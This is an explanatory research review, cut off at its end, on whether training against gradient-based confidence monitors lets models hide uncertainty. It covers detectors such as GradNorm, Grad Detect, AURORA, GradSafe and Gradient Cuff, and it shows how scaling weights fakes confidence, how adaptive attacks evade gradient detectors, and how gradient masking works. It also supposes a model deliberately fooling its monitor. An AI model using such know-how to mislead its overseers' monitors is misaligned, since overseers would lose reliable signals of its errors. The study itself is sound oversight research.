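# Can models trained against gradient-based confidence monitors learn to hide their uncertainty?

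## What is a gradient-based confidence monitor, and what would hiding from it mean?

A gradient-based confidence monitor is a detector that uses a neural network's gradients to estimate whether the network is unsure of an answer. For each number the network depends on, a gradient gives how fast an output, or a measure of error, would change if that number changed slightly. Those numbers include the weights (also called parameters), which training adjusts, and the values of the input. The hope is that these small changes affect well-supported answers differently from shaky ones. For example, *Grad Detect* (Kamat, Blake and Werness, 2026) uses gradients with respect to a language model's weights to predict whether the model's answer to a question is correct.

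When the monitor is not used in training, its mistakes are ordinary measurement errors. Using its output in training creates a problem, because training then favours networks that score well on the monitor. A network whose score improves may have learned more, or it may have changed only its gradients.

### A classifier and its gradients

Suppose a classifier sorts pictures into cats and dogs and receives each picture as two numbers, here $x = (3, 1)$. Its weights are $w = (1, -1)$, so the logit, or raw score, for "cat" is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 2$. The logit for "dog" is always 0. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so "cat" gets $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) = 0.88$ and "dog" gets 0.12. The classifier answers "cat" with a stated confidence of 0.88.

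Training needs a measure of error, usually cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. The loss is 0.13 if the picture shows a cat and 2.13 if it shows a dog.

Write $p$ for the probability of "cat", and let $y$ be 1 for a cat and 0 for a dog. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights (the parameter gradient) is $(p-y)x$, and the gradient with respect to the input (the input gradient) is $(p-y)w$. *SOAR* (Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2020) uses the input gradient formula in studying how to protect classifiers against tampered inputs. For a real cat, the parameter gradient is $(-0.36, -0.12)$, so raising the first weight by 0.01 would lower the loss by about 0.0036. The input gradient is $(-0.12, 0.12)$. A gradient norm measures a gradient's overall size as a single number. Using ordinary length as the norm, the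 parameter gradient has size 0.38 and the input gradient 0.17.

A deployed monitor doesn't have the correct label for this calculation, so it has to use something else. *GraN* (2020), a detector of misclassified images, uses the class the network predicted, and a large norm signals uncertainty. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) presents GradNorm, which compares the output with a uniform distribution, where every class has the same probability. In GradNorm, a large norm signals confidence. Small gradients can therefore signal confidence in one monitor and uncertainty in another. In what follows, a score "improves" when it moves towards "confident", whether the raw number rises or falls.

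### What the monitor is meant to detect

A model can be unsure for reasons that call for different remedies, and Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) survey attempts to separate them in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty by whether more data would remove them. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the model sees, because the question itself has several valid answers, as with the result of a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having seen too little relevant data, as with the capital of a small country that the training texts rarely mention. The review *Machine Learning* (2025) locates epistemic uncertainty in the model's parameters after training, which helps explain the interest in parameter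 gradients. If limited data left the weights loosely determined, the predictions to distrust are those that change sharply when the weights change.

Out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike those the model trained on, are an extreme case. A classifier has no "none of these" option unless someone builds one in, and it can still assign a high softmax probability to one of its classes. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

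A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example that out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The common summary measure, expected calibration error, is computed by grouping predictions into bins by confidence, then averaging the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Calibration is separate from accuracy. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a forecaster who gives the same base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell one case from another. A more accurate model can also be poorly calibrated. Guo and colleagues found that a 110-layer image network was more accurate than an older 5-layer one, but its confidence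 was far higher than its accuracy warranted.

Researchers grade monitors mostly by how well they rank cases. AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn case that should score high, such as a correct answer, scores higher than a randomly drawn case that should score low. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A deployed monitor also needs a threshold. Huang and colleagues describe the usual method, which accepts an input if its score reaches a cut-off chosen so that a high share of normal inputs, commonly 95%, is accepted. FPR95 (false positive rate at 95% true positive rate) is the share of out-of-distribution inputs accepted at the 95% cut-off. The name confuses newcomers because *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) and the work after it count the normal inputs as the positives.

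AUROC and FPR95 can give very different impressions of the same detector. On a large image benchmark, GradNorm clearly outperformed the plain softmax probability, with an average AUROC of 0.86 against 0.79 and an FPR95 of 55% against 77%. But at the standard threshold, it still accepted more than half of the foreign images.

Attackers can also evade a threshold deliberately. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) describes a detector that rejects any image whose input-gradient norm exceeds 2.45, a value chosen to keep false alarms near 5%. It caught at least 96% of the images that three standard attacks had altered to fool the classifier, but only 22% of those altered by an attack designed to avoid the detector. That attack changed only the image, whereas training against a monitor changes the network.

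### Three routes from the monitor into training

The most direct route adds the monitor's score to the loss. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the general form as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathcal{R}$ for the loss on the task, $\omega$ for the penalty and $\lambda$ for its strength. Training finds the gradient of a loss by backpropagation, working backwards through the layers from the error. With a gradient-based monitor $\omega$ already contains a gradient, so training has to take the gradient of a gradient.

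The technique predates the monitors. Drucker and Le Cun (1991) called it double backpropagation in *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*. In *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, Drucker and Le Cun (1992) explained that a network should do better on examples it has not seen if small changes to an input don't change its output. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, defines the classical version as the ordinary loss plus $\lambda$ times the squared norm of the input gradient, and notes that automatic differentiation software has made such terms trivial to implement. The same method can penalise parameter gradients.

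This route gives the model a lot of information about the monitor, because each weight receives the rate at which the score would change if that weight moved. In the cat example, suppose the monitor takes the predicted class as its label and uses the squared norm of the parameter gradient as its score, which is 0.142. Double backpropagation returns $-0.75$ for the first weight and $-0.25$ for the second, so raising either weight lowers the score. This calculation doesn't use the true label, so if the animal is a dog, the penalty still pushes just as hard towards "cat", and only the task loss counteracts it.

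A monitor's score can also serve as a reward in reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, the monitor scores them, and each update makes better-scoring answers more likely, which doesn't require differentiating the score. Fel and colleagues split the gradient of such an objective into a term that changes which answers the model produces and a term that changes the score of a given answer. The second term exists only if developers let gradients flow through the monitor.

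Without that flow, far less information gets through. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a reward supplies on the order of one bit per attempt, however long the answer, while supervised learning supplies an amount that grows with the number of tokens (word fragments). By that estimate, one of its runs, with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each, supplied about 320,000 bits. But the effect of so few bits need not be weak. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that reinforcement learning achieves gains that repeated supervised training on a model's own successful answers does not, although counting bits would predict the opposite.

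Blocking gradients from passing through the monitor's score does not keep the monitor fixed, because it computes that score from weights that every update changes. Blocking them still seems to matter. In experiments by Fel and colleagues, the original detector stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When gradients did pass, it degraded substantially in a test on reward hacking (winning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring). Their detectors used a network's internal activations, not its gradients, so these results give a reason to expect a difference for gradient monitors but don't show how large it would be.

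The remaining option is to use the monitor only after training, so that its results never change a model's weights. Developers train several models, run the monitor on each finished one, and discard those that fail. An Alignment Forum post, *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, explains why this might matter. The post is about tests for misaligned AI, but its arithmetic applies to any imperfect test. Suppose one model in ten is sound, and that 90% of sound models and 10% of unsound ones pass. Of 100 models, 9 sound and 9 unsound ones pass, so half of the models that pass are sound. Now suppose developers penalise failure during training instead, and that a tiny change to the weights is enough to make an unsound model pass. Then the proportion of sound models probably stays near one in ten, because training changes the test result without fixing the fault. The post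 presents this last step as a judgement about how training behaves rather than a theorem.

A reply, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects that the comparison assumes a fixed supply of sound models. Training on a test may weaken the test but also produce more sound models, and the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The objection is strong for gradient penalties, because Drucker and Le Cun reported that theirs improved generalisation. But selection gains little if all the candidates share the same flaw, and developers who use each round of results to design the next batch are again optimising against the monitor, though more slowly.

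### A test for hidden uncertainty

A model has hidden its uncertainty if, after training against the monitor, the monitor's scores indicate more confidence but the model is no more accurate. Researchers can test for this by measuring the scores and the accuracy before and after that training, on the same held-out inputs with known answers.

Doubling both of the cat classifier's weights, to $(2, -2)$, is enough to meet this description. Every logit doubles and keeps its sign, so the classifier gives the same answer as before to every possible picture, but its confidence in this cat rises from 0.88 to 0.98. The parameter-gradient norm falls from 0.38 to 0.06 for a monitor that uses the predicted class and rises from 1.20 to 1.52 for one that uses a uniform distribution. Both changes indicate higher confidence, although the classifier has learned nothing.

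Temperature scaling is a legitimate technique that rescales a model's logits by a single number, which developers fit on held-out data to bring confidence into line with accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes that this does not change the accuracy itself. A rise in confidence at constant accuracy can therefore be a correction rather than hiding, as it would be for a model that was right 90% of the time while stating 60% confidence. Expected calibration error cannot distinguish the two cases because, as *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) points out, it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The test therefore also needs the signed gap, confidence minus accuracy, from before training against the monitor began. A gradient norm is not a probability, so the equivalent check is whether the model is still right as often on inputs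 with a given score as it was before that training.

If a model has really learned something, this procedure will show its accuracy rising along with the score. A model that has read more about the small country names its capital correctly, so a monitor that reports less epistemic uncertainty is correct. Mixed cases are likely in practice, with accuracy rising a little and confidence rising a lot. For a fair coin toss there is nothing to learn, so any confidence above one half is unwarranted.

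The definition does not require an intention to deceive. Doubling two weights, for example, involves no plan. Fel and colleagues avoid the word "obfuscation" for a similar effect on their detectors because it suggests a wish to conceal, whereas training only follows whatever direction lowers the loss. A model that did intend to fool its monitor could produce the same measurements, so the test would not distinguish the two cases.

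Whether models can learn to hide their uncertainty therefore depends on whether a realistic network can produce a distorted signal, whether training produces one in preference to real learning, and whether anyone can detect it. The two-weight classifier shows only that distortion is possible in that classifier. Gradient masking is better evidence for larger networks, because defences against tampered images left gradients that no longer showed how the output changed for similar images. The evidence about what training produces is less direct. No published experiment appears to train a network against a gradient-based monitor, so the available evidence comes from gradient penalties adopted for other purposes and from language models rewarded for confidence. Distortion is easy to detect when someone has the correct answers. A model in use mostly gets questions for which nobody has them, so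 a checker needs some other signal that the training has not also distorted.

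## What do a network's gradients say about its uncertainty?

The first gradient monitors were based on the observation that training on an example barely changes a network's weights if the example fits what the network has already learned, but changes them a lot if it doesn't. An unfamiliar input should therefore produce a large gradient. Kwon, Prabhushankar and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropagated Gradient Representations for Anomaly Detection*, applied this idea to autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on the digit 0 can redraw curved edges but not the straight strokes of a 5, and its weights would have to change further before it could. They also constrained gradient directions during training to keep the gradients of normal and abnormal images apart, so in this case the training helped the detector.

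Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022), in *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, applied the idea to classifiers. In place of the missing correct label, they used one that marks every class as correct at once, which never occurs in training. In a classifier of small photographs, images altered by an attacker produced much larger gradients than the originals but nearly the same activations. They then trained a second, small network to separate normal from anomalous inputs by the size of the gradient at each layer. With photographs of house numbers as the anomalous images, its AUROC was above 0.99. But the second network had been trained on the same kinds of anomaly it was tested on. Huang and colleagues criticized an earlier version of the method for this. When they replaced the training anomalies with random noise, that version's FPR95 was 15 points worse than that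 of their own detector, GradNorm.

GradNorm, whose target is the uniform distribution, reverses this interpretation, so that a large gradient means a familiar input.

### How GradNorm turns a gradient into a score

Huang and colleagues compute GradNorm at the network's last layer. This layer receives numbers $h_1, \dots, h_m$, the features that earlier layers extracted from the image. It multiplies them by a weight matrix $W$ and adds a constant to get a logit $f_c$ for each of $C$ classes. Dividing the logits by a temperature $T$, normally 1, and applying the softmax gives the probabilities $p_c$.

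The score begins with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With the uniform distribution $u$ as the reference, it is

$$D(u\,\|\,p) = -\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\log p_c - \log C.$$

The divergence is zero when every class has the same probability, and it grows as the output concentrates on one class. Its derivative with respect to a logit is

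$$\frac{\partial D}{\partial f_c} = \frac{1}{T}\left(p_c-\frac{1}{C}\right) = -\frac{1}{CT}\left(1-Cp_c\right),$$

which is the gap between the probability of a class and its equal share, divided by the temperature. The weight $W_{ic}$ connects feature $h_i$ to logit $f_c$, so its derivative is the same expression multiplied by $h_i$. GradNorm adds up the absolute values of the derivatives for all the last layer's weights, which gives the $L_1$ norm of the gradient. Because every entry is a feature times a gap, the sum splits into two factors:

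$$S=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\left|\frac{\partial D}{\partial W_{ic}}\right|=\frac{UV}{CT},\qquad U=\sum_{i=1}^{m}|h_i|,\qquad V=\sum_{c=1}^{C}|1-Cp_c|.$$

$U$ is the total size of the features and $V$ is the distance of the output from uniform.

With three classes, $U = 10$ and $T = 1$, the probabilities $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ give $V = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.4 = 1$ and a score of $10/3 = 3.33$. The probabilities $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ give $V = 1.94 + 0.97 + 0.97 = 3.88$ and a score of 12.93. The confident output scores almost four times as high because it is much further from uniform.

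If the target is now the predicted class, the derivative with respect to a logit is $p_c - 1$ for that class and $p_c$ for the others, and the absolute values add up to twice the total probability of the other classes. With the same features, the norm is 10 for the hesitant output and 0.4 for the confident one. The confident output already puts nearly all its probability on the predicted class, so fitting that target requires almost no change.

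Huang and colleagues tried both the predicted class and the uniform target. With the predicted class, foreign images produced larger gradients than familiar ones, but the two groups overlapped heavily. On one set of foreign scenes, FPR95 was 48 points lower with the uniform target than with the predicted class.

### The ImageNet result and later tests

The 2021 test in which GradNorm beat the plain softmax probability used a classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The unfamiliar images came from four other collections and showed species, scenes, places and textures outside those classes. GradNorm had an average FPR95 of 54.70%, against 71.03% for the best competing method, the energy score. The energy score is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits and requires no gradient. On a second network design, GradNorm again had the lower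 rate, 41.00% against 51.29%.

Two other results from the same paper show where the advantage came from. First, $U$ alone gave an FPR95 of 71.00% and $V$ alone gave 73.18%, which is little or no better than the existing methods, while their product did much better. Second, the gradient worked best when taken at the last layer. The norm over all the network's weights gave 69.35%, and the norm over the first block of layers gave 73.52%. If large gradients revealed that a network needed new features for a strange image, the earlier layers should have been more useful, since they extract the features.

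GradNorm also became less reliable as networks grew. Within one family of models, average FPR95 rose from about 56% for a relatively small model to 66% for the largest. Huang and colleagues suggested that excess parameters make the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar inputs harder to tell apart. The trend comes from only five image classifiers, but it is a reason not to assume that larger models will be easier to monitor.

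Later work confirmed that GradNorm can detect out-of-distribution inputs, then improved on it. *GradOrth* (2023) reran GradNorm on ImageNet with another network and reported an FPR95 of 40.29% for it, against 58.41% for the energy score. *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) gave a small linear network a compressed version of the gradient itself, whereas GradNorm uses only the gradient's size. On ImageNet, this improved AUROC by about 5 points over the best of three competitors, including GradNorm.

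*Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) used a classifier of house numbers to test methods for detecting unfamiliar images. Its own gradient-based method scored above 0.99 on all six sets of unfamiliar images, while GradNorm, which also uses gradients, scored between 0.97 and 0.98. The energy score, a simple function of the logits, beat GradNorm on four of the six sets, so using gradients did not guarantee better detection.

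### Whether the gradient is needed at all

The formula $S = UV/(CT)$ can be evaluated without backpropagation, because $U$ and $V$ can be calculated from the features and probabilities the network produces when it processes the image. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) used this in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* to question whether gradients contribute anything to such detectors.

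For comparison they designed another gradient score, ExGrad. It draws a label from the model's own predicted probabilities, measures the gradient norm for that label and averages over all possible labels. At the last layer, ExGrad also splits into two factors:

$$S_{\text{ExGrad}}=\frac{2}{T}\,U\sum_{c=1}^{C}p_c(1-p_c).$$

The sum is large for a hesitant output and small for a confident one. In the three-class example, ExGrad is 12.4 for the hesitant output and 0.79 for the confident one, whereas GradNorm is higher for the confident one.

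Igoe and colleagues first compared the scores on three small image collections (handwritten digits, house numbers and small photographs). They ran six tests, pairing each collection as the familiar data with each of the others as the foreign data. They then repeated the comparison on the ImageNet benchmark that Huang and colleagues had used. The table gives average AUROC for last-layer versions of the gradient scores.

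| Score | Needs a gradient? | Small image sets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from uniform ($V$) | No | 0.935 | 0.816 |
| Energy | No | 0.910 | 0.827 |
| ExGrad | By definition, but not to compute | 0.925 | 0.694 |
| GradNorm | By definition, but not to compute | 0.906 | 0.864 |
| $U$ × energy | No | 0.896 | 0.879 |

On the small sets, GradNorm's output term alone outperformed the full score by 0.029. That margin is smaller than the variation between the six tests, and the full score was clearly better in one of them (0.995 against 0.948, with small photographs as the familiar data and house numbers as the foreign data). On ImageNet, the output term did worse than the full score, so the features matter there. But replacing $V$ with the energy score gave a better detector than GradNorm on all four ImageNet tests, also without using a gradient. A different norm for the features raised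 the average to 0.917, although Igoe and colleagues chose that norm using the test data and acknowledged that the comparison was unfair.

They also tested the explanation that unfamiliar inputs require new features. A network can move its output for one image towards uniform without learning anything general, by changing its answer for that image alone. So they built a score whose loss also included one ordinary training image from each class, which the network would have to keep classifying correctly. If the need for new features were the signal, gradients from the whole network should have been more informative than gradients from the last layer. The whole-network gradients were less informative, with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.925 for the last layer.

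The objection is decisive for last-layer GradNorm, because the identity is exact. It is weaker for gradients in general, because a gradient over the whole network also depends on the weights and activations of every earlier layer, and these can differ between two networks with the same features and outputs. Igoe and colleagues allowed that gradients might contain useful information. They argued only that whatever information existing methods used was easier to get in other ways.

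Last-layer GradNorm is no harder to fake than the network's outputs. With the number of classes and the temperature fixed, a network can raise its score only by making its probabilities more extreme or its features larger. Making the probabilities more extreme is ordinary overconfidence, and the features can grow without changing any output. Gradients from the whole network also depend on the output, because backpropagation starts from the difference between the output and the target, and the gradient at every layer contains that difference as a factor. When the target is the predicted class and the network gives it a probability of almost exactly 1, both the difference and the gradient are close to zero.

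### From gradient size to missing knowledge

GradNorm began as a detector, and its mathematical analysis came later. Grünefeld and colleagues instead started from a definition of epistemic uncertainty and derived a gradient norm from it.

They take a Bayesian approach. Many settings of the weights would fit the training data about equally well, and they define epistemic uncertainty about an answer as the variance of its predicted probability across those settings. Computing that variance directly would mean running the model with many different sets of weights, which is impractical for a large language model.

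The first approximation treats the probability as a straight-line function of the weights near their trained values $\theta^*$:

$$p(\theta)\approx p(\theta^*)+g^\top(\theta-\theta^*),\qquad g=\nabla_\theta\, p(\theta)\big|_{\theta=\theta^*}.$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the predicted probability, whereas GradNorm uses the gradient of a divergence. Since $p(\theta^*)$ is a constant, only the second term varies, and the variance is

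$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta[p(\theta)]\approx g^\top\Sigma\, g,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. It records how loosely the data determine each weight and how the weights vary together. A model with a billion weights has a covariance matrix with a billion rows and a billion columns. The second approximation therefore assumes that all weights are equally uncertain and vary independently, so that $\Sigma=\sigma^2 I$. The estimate becomes $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. The constant $\sigma^2$ doesn't affect the ranking of answers from one model, so Grünefeld and colleagues set it to 1 and use the squared gradient norm. The same expansion gives $p(1-p)$ as the aleatoric estimate, which needs no gradient.

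In the cat-and-dog classifier with $x = (3,1)$ and $p = 0.88$, the gradient of the probability is $g = p(1-p)x$. The epistemic estimate is its squared length, 0.110, and the aleatoric estimate is 0.105. In any two-class network, $g$ is $p(1-p)$ times the sensitivity of the logit to the weights, so the epistemic estimate, like the aleatoric one, depends on the model's output confidence. Doubling the classifier's weights changes none of its predicted classes but lowers the epistemic estimate from 0.110 to 0.003.

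The assumption that all weights are equally and independently uncertain looks crude, and Grünefeld and colleagues defend it mainly by criticising the alternative. Estimating the covariance properly requires the training data, which most language model developers don't release. Researchers would have to substitute other text, which introduces its own bias. Grünefeld and colleagues demonstrated this with a classifier of newsgroup posts for which they had the training data. Estimates built from posts on a single topic understated uncertainty on that topic. Treating all weights alike preserved the ranking from the full data better than any single-topic estimate, with a rank correlation of 0.979 compared with 0.920 to 0.962. They also argue from theory that the assumption should become more accurate as networks grow.

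To check the estimate, they trained networks small enough for a sampling method to explore the plausible weights, and compared $\|g\|^2$ with the variance it is meant to approximate. On classification problems, the rank correlation ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. It was lowest for a small network separating concentric rings and highest when the model was simple and suited the problem. On predicting a curved numerical function, it was 0.81, compared with 0.97 for a method that estimated the covariance. As network size increased on a version of the rings problem, the correlation fell and then recovered to 0.87 at about a million weights. They also tested networks of up to about 100 million weights, against a less exact reference that needed less compute. The language models they later studied have billions of weights, so the estimate's accuracy on those models is an extrapolation.

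Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* that whether uncertainty counts as epistemic or aleatoric depends on what the model can observe and represent. Two classes that overlap when the model has one measurement may separate completely when it has two, in which case the uncertainty that seemed irreducible was missing knowledge. They also report that several researchers reject the Bayesian split between the two kinds altogether for language models. If those critics are right, a large $\|g\|^2$ still shows that a small change in the weights would alter the answer, but calling this "missing knowledge" requires a further argument.

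### The split result on language models

Grünefeld and colleagues then tested whether the estimates predict wrong answers from four language models. Because each answer is a sequence of tokens, they took the gradient of the average token probability, which needs one backward pass. The questions came from TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, and TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions. One rival method, P(True), prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is correct. Another, semantic entropy, samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how much they vary in meaning.

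| Method | TriviaQA (AUROC) | TruthfulQA (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Aleatoric estimate | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Epistemic estimate (squared gradient norm) | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Both estimates combined | 0.61 | 0.63 |

The combined estimate was the best method on TruthfulQA, while the squared gradient norm was close to chance on TriviaQA. The paper's explanation is that a model can be as settled on a wrong fact as on a right one. Small changes to its weights then leave the wrong answer in place, so the gradient doesn't reveal the error. The model is more likely to be in conflict over a misconception, the kind of error TruthfulQA tests, because the misconception competes with the truth.

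The gradient also accounts for only part of the 0.63, since the aleatoric estimate, which uses only output probabilities, reached 0.60. The improvement from adding the gradient was statistically significant on TruthfulQA but not on TriviaQA. Results varied widely between models. For Phi-4, the gradient estimate alone reached 0.63 on TruthfulQA. Grünefeld and colleagues concluded that the variation currently rules out relying on the estimates to judge individual answers.

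Uncertainty methods that don't use gradients also depend on the type of question. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested 16 such methods on questions rewritten in three ways. One version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several answers, and the third left out information needed to answer. They scored each method by how well it chose which answers to reject, with 0 for random rejection and 1 for a perfect order. Every method did worse when the test included anything beyond the single-answer questions. For example, asking the model to state its confidence scored 0.611 on single-answer questions and 0.262 on those with several valid answers. So a monitor that performs well on one set of questions may be suited mainly to that kind of question.

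Grünefeld and colleagues also fitted a predictor of correctness to the uncertainty estimates from three language models and applied it to a fourth. It did no better than chance, and sometimes the relation between gradient norm and correctness reversed. Each model has its own unknown $\sigma^2$, so the same norm can correspond to different levels of uncertainty in different models. Training a model against a monitor could also change its $\sigma^2$, although the change may be smaller than the difference between two developers' models because the trained model is much more similar to the original. A fall in its gradient norms therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has become more certain, let alone more knowledgeable.

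### Monitors that compare gradient directions

Most recent monitors for language models use the direction of a gradient, which a norm discards. An early example, *GradSafe*, is designed to detect harmful requests. A jailbreak prompt is written to get a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) noticed that when they paired such prompts with the reply "Sure", the parameter gradients were similar in certain parts of the network. Safe prompts with the same reply gave different patterns.

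GradSafe finds those parts using only two safe and two unsafe prompts. It divides the model's weight matrices into about 2.5 million rows and columns and keeps the ones whose gradients best separate the two kinds of prompt. For a new prompt, it computes the gradient for the reply "Sure" and measures its cosine similarity to the stored unsafe gradients, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. On a set of real user prompts, GradSafe scored 0.755 for the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Llama Guard, a version of the same underlying model trained on about 10,000 examples, scored 0.635.

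Kamat and colleagues use a similar construction in Grad Detect to predict wrong answers. They pair each question with two fixed replies, "Sure" and "Unfortunately", and take the gradient of the loss on each reply at every layer. They average these gradients over questions with known outcomes, separately for correct answers, incorrect answers and cases where the model declined to answer. A small transformer network then predicts the outcome for a new question from how similar its gradients are to these averages at each layer. Because the gradients are computed without the answer the model actually gives, Grad Detect estimates whether the model tends to get this kind of question right, not whether a particular answer is correct.

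On TriviaQA, Grad Detect's AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.86 across eleven models, compared with 0.73 to 0.79 for the model's output confidence. Grünefeld and colleagues obtained only 0.52 with the squared norm, also on TriviaQA. Part of that gap must come from differences in the models and the selection of questions, because semantic entropy also scored higher in Kamat and colleagues' tests (0.74 to 0.81) than in Grünefeld and colleagues' (0.55). Grad Detect also learns from labelled answers, which the squared norm does not use.

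*AURORA* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) does compute the gradient from the answer itself. It calculates how the weights would change if the model took one training step on the answer, without taking that step. It then measures whether the change would turn a few rows or columns of a weight matrix much more than the rest, and how far it would rotate the matrix away from its main directions. A trained classifier combines the two measures into a single classification.

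Zhang and colleagues compared AURORA with HARP, a detector that uses the model's internal activations and no gradients. When training and test questions came from the same set, HARP was slightly ahead on all four models. On Llama 3, for example, its average balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on true answers and on false ones) was 0.953, against 0.942 for AURORA. AURORA often did better on unfamiliar question sets. When Zhang and colleagues trained each detector on one set and averaged its results over all four sets, AURORA led in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and training set. Some transfers were still barely better than guessing, which would score 0.5. For example, an AURORA classifier trained on one set of questions for Llama 3 scored 0.56 on another.

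These comparisons don't settle whether gradients contain information that activations lack. Kamat and colleagues report that Grad Detect beat an activation-based detector by a clear margin, but that detector used only the last layer, while Grad Detect used all layers. HARP's narrow lead suggests that a better activation-based detector can close the gap, at least on familiar kinds of question.

Measuring the direction of gradients does protect a monitor against changes in their length alone. In the cat classifier, the gradient of the loss is always a multiple of the input, so inflating the classifier's confidence changes the gradient's length but not the line it lies on. Grad Detect would be similarly unaffected if every gradient in a language model shrank by the same factor. AURORA would be partly affected because, for small steps, its measure of rotation would fall roughly in proportion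 to the gradient, though its measure of unevenness would stay the same. Real training changes gradients far less uniformly and can also turn them. Both groups kept the language model's original weights fixed, so their results don't show how long a trained detector stays accurate once the model changes.

*Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) describes another detector of jailbreak prompts, one that doesn't use backpropagation. It defines "refusal loss" as the probability that a model does not refuse a given prompt, and estimates it by sampling several replies and counting refusals. If most replies are refusals, the detector rejects the prompt immediately. Otherwise it adds small random changes to the prompt's numerical representation, samples more replies and estimates the gradient from the changes in refusal loss. Harmful prompts that get past the first check tend to have a large gradient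 norm, because the model is close to refusing them and a small change can affect whether it does. The detector therefore rejects prompts whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold, which Hu and colleagues set using harmless prompts so that it rejects no more than a chosen share of them, such as 5%. On one model, Gradient Cuff cut the average success rate of six kinds of attack from 76.7% to 25.7%.

Gradient Cuff needs many more calls to the model than backpropagation does, because each random change to the input needs its own set of sampled replies, and its estimate is noisy when there are few samples. But it measures how the model's behaviour actually changes for nearby inputs, while a backpropagated gradient only predicts that change and can be wrong.

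## What is gradient masking, and how did it mislead tests of adversarial defences?

The best-documented cases of misleading gradients come from research on adversarial examples. An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that a person would hardly notice, but enough to make a network misclassify it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) mostly limited the change in each colour value of an image to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 256 brightness levels.

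Testers usually search for such inputs by following the input gradient. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 values, too many to try every combination, but the gradient shows how a small change to each value would affect the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats with a new gradient. If hundreds of steps produce no error, the tester may conclude that the network is robust.

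For the cat picture $(3, 1)$ and the classifier with weights $(1, -1)$, the input gradient is $(-0.12, 0.12)$. The attack therefore lowers the first value and raises the second. Changing each by 1 gives $(2, 2)$, where the logit is 0 and the classes tie. Any further change in the same direction gives "dog".

A gradient can also serve as an estimate of how much change an image can withstand. If the loss kept rising at its current rate, the smallest change that causes an error would be, as *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* puts it,

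$$\varepsilon(x)=\frac{\ell_0-\ell(x)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|},$$

where $\ell(x)$ is the current loss and $\ell_0$ is the smallest loss at which the classifier is wrong. For the cat picture this is $(0.693-0.127)/0.238$, or about 2.4. The true figure is 1, because the loss rises faster as the picture approaches the boundary between the classes.

Now suppose the classifier first rounds each input value to the nearest whole number. A tiny change to the picture has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the formula gives an infinite safe distance. But changing each value by 1.6 produces $(1.4, 2.6)$, which rounds to $(1, 3)$, and the classifier outputs "dog". This is gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer shows how the output behaves nearby, but the weakness it would have revealed remains.

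### How gradients fail, and how testers recover them

Athalye and colleagues call masking "obfuscated gradients" when it results from a defence's design, rather than from the network learning misleading gradients in training. They describe three forms and a remedy for each.

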